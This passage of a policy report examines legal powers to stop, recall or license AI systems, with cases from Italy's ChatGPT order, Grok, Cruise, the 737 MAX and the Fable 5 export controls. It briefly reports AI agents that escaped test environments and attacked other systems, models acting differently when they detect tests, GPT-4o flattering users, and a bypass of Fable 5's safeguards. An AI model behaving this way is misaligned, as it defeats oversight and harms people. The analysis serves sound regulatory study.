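| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | A serious incident | Suspension, recall or reassessment of the system |

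China's rules give regulators the most control over what a service tells the public. The 2026 measures on chatbots that imitate human companions go somewhat further, requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop it, and to keep the records. App stores must refuse or remove products that break the rules, which gives regulators another way to act if the provider won't cooperate.

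South Korea's emergency shutdown power is the broadest on paper, because the head of any central government agency can use it. Perez doubts that it would work in an emergency, since no institution is responsible for preparing for one. An agency that has never spoken to the company would have to find the right engineer within hours. The power wouldn't help the welfare applicants either, because a refused benefit rarely puts a life in imminent danger. South Korea's newer AI law might help them, but only after an investigation.

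Vietnam's law is the clearest about who must correct or withdraw a system. Companies must act after a serious incident, and the authority can order a suspension or recall "when necessary", whether or not the companies have acted. Systems that were running before the law took effect in March 2026 have a year to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the authority can still order a suspension if it decides that a system could cause serious harm. The EU gave welfare agencies until 2030 to make older systems comply, with no comparable power to suspend them in the meantime.

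### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. He checked each for a binding requirement to stop a system, which could be an authority's power to order a halt, a company's duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the means of stopping. Only seven had one: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, and the two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and one Vietnamese law in the table.

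California's version of such a provision is narrow. If a customer alters an image generator so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the company that licensed it must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but everyone else can keep using the generator.

Perez found only one binding provision that applies to the general-purpose model underlying the systems, Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act. If a model from outside the EU misbehaves in a hundred products, non-EU authorities would have to act against each product separately or find a power in another law.

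Stop powers are probably more common than the count of seven suggests. Thirteen of the forty instruments are similar state laws on companion chatbots. If they counted as one, the proportion would rise from 7 in 40 to 7 in 28. Another eight are voluntary standards and company frameworks, which can't bind anybody. More importantly, Perez left out general law and ordinary enforcement remedies, such as court injunctions. The count therefore omits the export controls that the US government used in June 2026 to make Anthropic cut off its most advanced models, and the data protection law that Italy used against ChatGPT.

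Perez also finds that no public authority in the EU can press the "stop button" that Article 14 requires in high-risk systems, because the Act gives the button to the people who oversee the system in use. This is true but has limited practical importance. As he acknowledges in a note, the Act's definition of recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have. An authority can therefore order someone else to press the button, but only through Article 79.

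His stronger point concerns AI agents, which act through several computers at once. Stopping the model prevents new decisions but doesn't cancel instructions the agent has already sent. Cutting the agent off from one tool may lead it to use another. Different companies usually control these parts, and none of the forty instruments provides for stopping several parts together. One company could fully comply with an order while the agent's payments and messages kept going out.

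The AI Kill Switch Act would fill part of this gap in the United States. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, block one identified pattern of use, and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after an incident of a kind defined in the bill.

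The third measure would probably be the most useful, because it would let the government block the use of a model for hacking, for instance, without taking the model away from everyone who uses it to write letters. The bill would also require developers to preserve the model's weights and operating records during a stop, so that a shutdown wouldn't destroy the evidence of what went wrong. But it sets no order for applying the measures, and it doesn't cover the companies that supply the servers, chips or electricity. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

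### ChatGPT in Italy

In an early case that went from order to repair, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, that it had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, that ChatGPT made false statements about people, and that nothing stopped young children from using it. OpenAI blocked access from Italy within about a day.

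On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted. The company published a fuller privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

Few regulators have obtained so many changes to an AI service so quickly. The Garante could act before finishing its investigation, and it was dealing with the one company that controlled the service, OpenAI, which wanted its Italian users back. It also gave OpenAI a list of changes that engineers and lawyers could complete in weeks.

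OpenAI mostly changed the terms on which it offered the service. The model still invented facts about real people, which had been one of the Garante's reasons for acting. OpenAI said it was technically unable to correct such errors and offered to delete information instead. The Garante accepted that as enough to let the service return. An order under data protection law can require a company to inform people, give them choices and respect their objections. It is poorly suited to making a language model truthful when nobody knows how to do that reliably.

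The Garante did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, some twenty months after the service returned. It set the fine at €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate because it was nearly twenty times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then Italians had been using the corrected service for almost three years, so the correction had not depended on the fine. This gives authorities a good reason to seek a repair before they pursue a fine.

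### Sexualised images made with Grok

The second case involved many authorities, and the repair was less complete. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Around the turn of 2026, users found that it would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them nearly naked. Users did this on a huge scale, often in public replies to the women themselves.

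Authorities reached for whatever law they had:

- Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines soon followed.
- Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content.
- California's attorney general sent xAI a letter on 16 January demanding that it stop.
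- The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
- A court in Amsterdam, in a case brought by a Dutch organisation against online abuse, ordered xAI in March to stop producing such images of people in the Netherlands or pay €100,000 a day.

The company changed Grok twice while most of these actions were still at an early stage. On 9 January X limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but also let people pay to make abusive ones. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such requests in places where they were illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February.

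The repair only partly worked. Grok's public account largely stopped posting such pictures, but the chatbot could still make them two weeks after xAI announced the change. In private tests in January, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people shown did not consent. It produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 requests and for 29 of 43 in a second round. These figures don't measure how often abuse succeeded, because the reporters' requests were not a random sample of what users ask.

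The product changed most in its public posts, which were the part most regulators and journalists could see. Before lifting a block because of a company's announcement, an authority should run a few dozen tests through every route to the model, including the separate app and website. The three Asian governments gave xAI a strong reason to act quickly but gave up that leverage within about three weeks.

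Nobody could use the AI Act because its ban on such systems took effect only on 2 December 2026, as 高 reports. If the same thing happened now, European authorities could act against the AI system itself, not only against the platform that spread the images.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The EU's powers over general-purpose models remain largely unused. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August the Office sent providers a document headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de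 détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes this as the first use of the new powers and reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

Cornelißen reports that more than thirty providers received requests, mainly companies that had not yet been in informal contact with the Office. This was a sensible start, since a regulator first needs to know which companies have done their paperwork. It also meant that the first round did not target the two companies whose agents had just broken into other people's systems.

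On 11 September, the day researchers published details of the attack on RubyGems, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave his warning about recalls and said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. He thinks a recall is unlikely, but advises companies that build on these models to make sure they can switch to another. If enough of them do, a recall would be less disruptive and the threat of one would be more credible.

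A recall would still be a poor remedy for these incidents, because the main thing left to correct was how the companies ran their tests. The warning makes more sense as pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to offer serious commitments.

Both companies received formal requests in October, and the Commission asked them for more information in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about changes in practice is the most important for correction, because the answers will show whether the companies have already done what an order would require.

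Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. By early December, four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, Stanciuc reports. It had not ordered any provider to change, restrict or withdraw a model.

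Four months is a short time for a case of this size, and the dispute over whether the Act covers testing is a good reason for care. Italy's Garante, by contrast, issued its order ten days after the OpenAI data leak that prompted it, and worked out the details afterwards. The Commission has a comparable power to order interim measures in urgent cases. It has probably not used it because both companies say they have already stopped the conduct, which makes urgency hard to argue.

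### Proportionality and the courts

A company can challenge an order in court, so the authority has to choose a measure it can defend. EU law requires the measure to be proportionate, meaning it must suit its purpose and go no further than necessary. If restoring an old version would end the wrongful refusals, the official will struggle to justify a nationwide ban on the screening product. She would have a much better case for the ban if the company had already tried and failed twice to repair the product.

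National courts review the orders of national authorities, and the EU's General Court reviews the Commission's decisions. Challenging a Commission decision doesn't automatically suspend it. The company has to persuade the court to suspend the decision, usually by showing that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. This rule favours correction, because with automatic suspension a lawsuit could keep a dangerous model on the market for years.

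A US court can block a regulator's stop order for being too broad, as one did with offshore drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The US Department of the Interior responded with a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Hornbeck, a company that served the rigs, sued, and in June a federal judge blocked the moratorium. As Perez recounts, the judge called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and criticised the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

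An order to halt every advanced AI model because one company's agents had escaped would invite the same objection. The authority would need evidence about each model, or at least a reason to think the models share the flaw. A pause on all tests that use the same vulnerable package installer would be easier to defend than a pause on all tests.

However, the judge's approach may allow an authority to stop only the rig or model that has already failed. Right after an accident, nobody may know which others have the same weakness, and the authority would have to assess each one before acting. A short stop with a fixed end date and a clear account of what the authority needs to find out is a reasonable compromise, though having an end date did not save the first moratorium.

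In the Gulf, the company's victory achieved little. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one with much the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his injunction had prohibited only the first moratorium. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf, permits for deepwater wells fell by about 71 per cent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to a study that Perez cites. The spill would have caused some of that damage whatever the government did.

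The appeals court's reading could also help an AI company avoid an order. If the official prohibits version 4.2 of the screening product, the company can release version 4.3 a week later with the same fault and argue that the order doesn't cover it. The official would do better to prohibit any version that wrongly flags valid claims from small clinics more often than the company has declared.

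## Licences and permits as a means of correction

If the screening product needed a permit to run, the official would not have to word her order so carefully. She could suspend the permit, which would make it unlawful to run either version 4.2 or version 4.3 until the company satisfied her that the fault was gone. Most AI systems do not need a permit. In the EU and the United States, a company can usually sell a chatbot or a hiring tool without prior approval, and an authority that wants to stop it has to justify doing so. Passenger aircraft, driverless taxis in California and public chatbots in China do need approval first.

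### Who has to prove what

The authority still needs grounds to suspend a permit, but they can be weaker than proof of a breach. Once the permit is suspended, running the system at all is an offence, so nobody has to show what the software did on a particular day. The company also has to produce the evidence for starting again, and the system stays off while there is doubt. In an open market, the company benefits from doubt because the system stays in use while the authority investigates.

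In the welfare case, suppose the official needs six months to evaluate the screening product. At twenty wrong refusals a working day, about 2,600 people would lose their benefit before she could order anything. Under a permit system, she could suspend the product before evaluating it. The company would lose its revenue, and the agency its screening, for those six months.

How sure a regulator should be of a fault before suspending a system depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a week of faulty operation does ten times as much harm as a week of sound operation does good, a suspension is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. An authority that must prove a fault on the balance of probabilities cannot act until the chance passes 50 per cent. When the chance is between those two figures, a permit system prevents harm that an open market allows.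 The argument is much weaker for software that ranks emergency calls, because switching it off may hurt as many people as leaving it on.

(The contrast is one of degree, since EU law also lets authorities act fast in urgent cases.)

A permit also gives the company a reason to share what it knows. California says OpenAI answered its subpoena sparingly. A company whose permit was suspended would stay suspended if it answered questions that way.

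### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

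Cruise's representatives met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they showed ended when the taxi first stopped, and they did not disclose that it had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run a commercial service and its permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel.

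The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it saw the full video. It gave two grounds for suspending the commercial permit: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said only that the cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner", not that they would do the same thing again.

The DMV went further in a parallel order on the testing permit, although the taxi in the crash had not been running under that permit. California DMV (2023) reasoned that the test cars posed an unreasonable risk until the department could determine whether they were safe. It reached that conclusion after one crash, whereas proving a defect under the federal vehicle safety statute usually takes a significant number of failures.

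Cruise's silence also led to a criminal case. The company had to report the crash to NHTSA. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, recounts that employees tried to show the regulator the whole video, but technical trouble kept the part with the dragging from playing. They sent the video that afternoon but left the dragging out of the written report and did not correct it ten days later. Cruise accepted a $500,000 fine in November 2024, thirteen months after the crash, whereas the state had taken the cars off the road within weeks, partly because of a similar omission.

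California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension. The department would restore the permits only once Cruise had met its requirements to its satisfaction. Cruise could request a hearing, but the suspension would continue in the meantime, and police could impound any car that ran under a suspended permit. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could keep working on the fault. Regulators can also use permits to impose narrower limits, such as California's freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026.

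Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states two days after the suspension. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars for a software update meant to keep them still after a crash of this kind. The immediate repair took about five weeks, but the service never came back. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise had lost its leadership and about a quarter of its staff. In September, Engadget's *Cruise resumes operations in California, thankfully with human drivers* (2024) described a return limited to human-driven mapping cars. Fortune (2024) reported that by October some test cars in Houston had nobody behind the wheel, but a safety driver in the passenger seat could stop the car.

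On 10 December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's taxi service, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) reports that the business had cost GM $1.3 billion that year and brought in little revenue. GM might have given up anyway, since Ford and Volkswagen had already abandoned similar plans. But a year off the road can't have helped while Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept expanding.

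The suspension worked as a correction because it removed the danger and established what had happened. It may also have done far more harm than the DMV intended, because a temporary stop can end a service that is expensive to keep idle. The order required Cruise to show "appropriate action" on the deficiencies but did not specify a test the cars had to pass. An authority that suspends a permit could reduce this risk by quickly publishing what evidence would be enough to lift the suspension.

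### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner needs government approval for its design, and each aircraft needs its own certificate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The design included a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated it was too high. On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

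The FAA then reviewed its oversight of MCAS. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a February 2019 draft of the review found no non-compliance by Boeing and nothing that required corrective action. An authority that relied on this review and could act only against a breach would have had no grounds to intervene, even though the software had already contributed to a fatal crash.

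An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* reports that China's regulator grounded the model the next day, the first in the world to do so. DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* says the regulator cited a principle of zero tolerance for safety hazards. On the same day, the FAA told other countries' authorities that it had no data to draw conclusions from, and let the aircraft keep flying.

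*EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2019) reports that the EU's aviation regulator suspended 737 MAX flights on 12 March, which it called a precaution. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" (FAA update log, 2021).

He changed his position within a day. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials the two aircraft's flight paths overlaid and told them about a part from the wreckage showing that the wing flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS can act. The FAA grounded the fleet at 3 p.m. It based its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), on "the possibility of a shared cause" that needed further investigation. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. Anyone with a substantial interest in the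 order had 60 days to ask a court to review it.

All these regulators could act before anyone had established the cause. China and the EU treated the unexplained second crash as reason enough to ground the aircraft, while the FAA waited for data linking it to the first. The power to act on weak evidence helps only if the regulator is willing to use it. The FAA may have been more reluctant because it had approved the design itself.

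In April 2019 the FAA expected Boeing's finished software within weeks, but the grounding lasted 20 months. During that time, updated software prevented a test aircraft's flight computers from starting properly. Regulators also objected to wires that ran too close together in about twelve places. Boeing found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft it inspected. Some of these faults would probably have been found without the grounding, but because of it the aircraft were not carrying passengers at the time.

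The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, on conditions that went beyond a software update. Boeing had redesigned MCAS so that it compared two sensors and did not activate repeatedly. Airlines had to install the new software, move the wires and give their pilots new training. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, each aircraft also needed a sensor test and a readiness flight. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022) states that operators had to complete the corrective work before further flight. FAA staff individually inspected the aircraft built during the grounding.

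The case also shows the limits of prior approval, since the approval system did far more good after the crashes than before them. The 737 MAX had passed a far more thorough official assessment than any chatbot has, but its approval rested partly on Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react.

### Proposals to license frontier models

Several people have proposed a similar system for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licences for training or releasing such models and warned that regulators might come to serve the industry. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published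 an outline for a licensing body in September 2023. Two years later they introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing an advanced system. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals.

A licence would give authorities the most leverage before a release, when they need it most, because a company eager to launch will answer questions that it might later resist for months. If the licence covered development as well as sale, an authority could have suspended OpenAI's hacking tests on the day the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, without having to settle whether product law applies to a model under test. OpenAI would have had to show that its test environment was secure before resuming. Under current law, the European Commission was still assessing the company's written answers in early December.

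Delay is the most obvious drawback of licensing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that its Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. A three-month licensing review would have made defenders wait that much longer to find and repair those flaws. It would also have delayed attackers' use of that model, but not their use of others.

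A harder problem is deciding what the company would have to prove. The DMV could recognise unsafe driving when it saw the video, and the FAA had detailed standards for aircraft. Nobody has an equivalent standard for a model that writes software, gives medical advice and plays chess. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test. An authority that can't define "safe" will tend either to approve any application with complete paperwork or to refuse licences for reasons applicants can't predict.

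Narrower licence conditions would help. An inspector can check that a test environment has no route to the internet, that someone is watching the agents, and that the company can shut a model down within minutes. These conditions would address the faults that have caused trouble in testing, though they would not make the model itself safe.

Licences may also protect the companies that already have them. If an application costs $20 million, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 40 per cent of the money raised by a start-up with $50 million in funding. Some people were suspicious of Altman's support for licensing for this reason. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting who may develop powerful models would concentrate power in a few hands.

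Legislators could exempt smaller firms. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But the law would then not cover a small firm that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

The computing threshold also becomes less useful over time, as Anthropic acknowledges. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take fewer than 10^25 in less than three and a half years. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. Such a threshold would track the danger better, but a company might not know whether it needed a licence until it had trained the model.

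A licence for one version also raises the question of when an altered version needs a new one. If every update needs a new licence, the authority will spend its time on trivial changes. If the company decides which updates matter, it can classify a risky update as minor, as providers of high-risk systems can under the AI Act.

### The position in the United States

The US government has no general licensing system for models. President Trump's Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 recognises the risks of frontier models and agents. But as Perez points out, section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. This wording only withholds a power, so Congress could still require licences by statute.

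In practice, the government gained something close to a power of prior permission within weeks. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using that model and Mythos 5. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, but trained a filter to block it, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under protest.

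These episodes resemble a permit system, except that the companies had no published standard to meet and no hearing to ask for. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

On 16 October Politico revealed a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. According to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill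 with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the block.

Independent evaluators would register with the department and examine companies and their models periodically. The companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

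This is close to the opposite of a licence, because the model stays available unless the government proves its case. The word "imminent" makes that case especially hard to prove. Suppose an evaluator finds that anyone who knows a trick can get usable instructions for a biological weapon. The danger is grave, but the government might have to show that someone was about to use the instructions. Anthropic's own June framework had a looser test, a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not meet the October test, since it injured nobody and there is no sign that it caused damage on the scale that test requires.

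Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. He argues that the draft could prevent stronger regulation later and would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. The last point depends on whether the bill would displace other powers, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used in June.

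Anthropic replied that the bill contained the proposals it had advocated openly since June, which it called "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company conceded the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. This concession does not change the test for blocking a model.

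After what happened in June, Anthropic has good reason to want a court involved, but the court doesn't have to act first. Cruise could ask for a hearing, and the airlines could go to an appeals court, while the stop remained in force. A bill on that pattern would let the government halt a release on preliminary evidence for, say, two weeks, and then require the government to persuade a judge. The company would still get a hearing, and the public would be protected in the meantime.

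### Filing in China

China already requires prior permission for many public chatbots. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, which also contain the suspension powers, a provider must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials test the model, and the provider can't lawfully launch until they accept the filing. Companies that only use AI internally are exempt, and those that build an app on a model that has already passed go through a simpler registration.

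China uses numerical thresholds to define what a company must prove. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers are to assemble at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. Much of the test concerns politically forbidden content. The standard also covers discrimination and other harms, but a model that is very good at hacking could still pass.

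By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them in that year. A regulator can therefore require prior permission on a large scale without stopping companies from launching products, at least when the test is mostly about content. Much less is known about refusals, because the Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, lists only the services that pass. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. It passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months.

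Most publicly known removals involve services without the required approval. Apple took more than 100 AI apps out of its Chinese store in August 2023, shortly before the measures took effect. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign whose targets included unfiled services. The figure also covers other violations, such as tools for faking people's faces and voices, so it doesn't show how many products lacked a filing. Unfiled services are easy cases for a regulator because it can look up a filing number in minutes, without the investigation needed to prove that a chatbot's answers break the rules.

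## Taking a system out of use when it is hosted, copied or openly released

Only whoever controls the computers running an AI system can carry out an order to stop it. A provider that runs every copy can stop the system in minutes. When Apple removed AI apps from its Chinese store, it stopped new downloads, but phones that already had the apps kept them. Once thousands of strangers have downloaded a model, nobody can stop all the copies.

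### Switching off a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that the provider owns or rents, and users only send it requests. The provider can close access by refusing every request, roll back by replacing the faulty version with an earlier one, or keep the model running behind a filter that blocks some uses.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Late on 27 April the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI acted without an order, but an authority could expect a similar pace from a willing provider that has kept the old version.

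A rollback can also make things worse. In August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and obsolete code on the eighth began sending unintended orders. Staff responded by removing the new software from the seven updated servers, which then ran the obsolete code too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A provider that keeps an old model for emergencies should therefore check periodically that the model still works with the software around it.

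Blocking certain people is harder than blocking certain uses. A provider can guess which country a user is in from their internet address, which the user can disguise, but cannot infer their citizenship from it. For this reason, a restriction on foreigners led to a worldwide withdrawal in June 2026.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

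On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the US government that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not explain the threat.

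The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. It barred every foreign national from both models without a licence, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

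The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic had needed no licence to serve a customer in Canada, but once the letter arrived, doing so without one would have been an offence. Because the order did not rest on a breach of AI rules, the government had no past violation to prove and could act within a day.

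The department cited two legal grounds (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

It's doubtful that either ground covers a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends questions and receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. The military intelligence rule also concerns listed countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from any country.

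The department could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained about this practice. Harvard Law Review finds the reply unconvincing. Export rules don't treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable form as an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order.

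The two sides also disagreed about the danger. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global (2026)).

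Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) answers that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found only minor, known software flaws. No tester had found a general way around the safeguards. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow bypass, and argued that the same standard would therefore stop all new releases. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

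Anthropic's later tests support its case, because several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Switching off Fable therefore did little to keep that ability from attackers. The government could still argue that one narrow bypass might lead to a wider one, and that it was worth taking Fable offline for a few days to find out. But that would justify a pause for everyone better than a ban by nationality, since Americans could misuse a bypass just as easily.

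On 26 June, a second letter let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms waited longer.

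In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter with the government's help. The company reports that in more than 99 per cent of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also stops harmless programming requests more often. Because attacks are rare, even a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose users send 10 million programming requests a day and 1,000 of them are attempts at misuse. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the attempts and wrongly stops 1 per cent of everything else would block 990 attempts and about 100,000 harmless requests. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the users who sent them would still get an answer.

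### Models inside other companies' products

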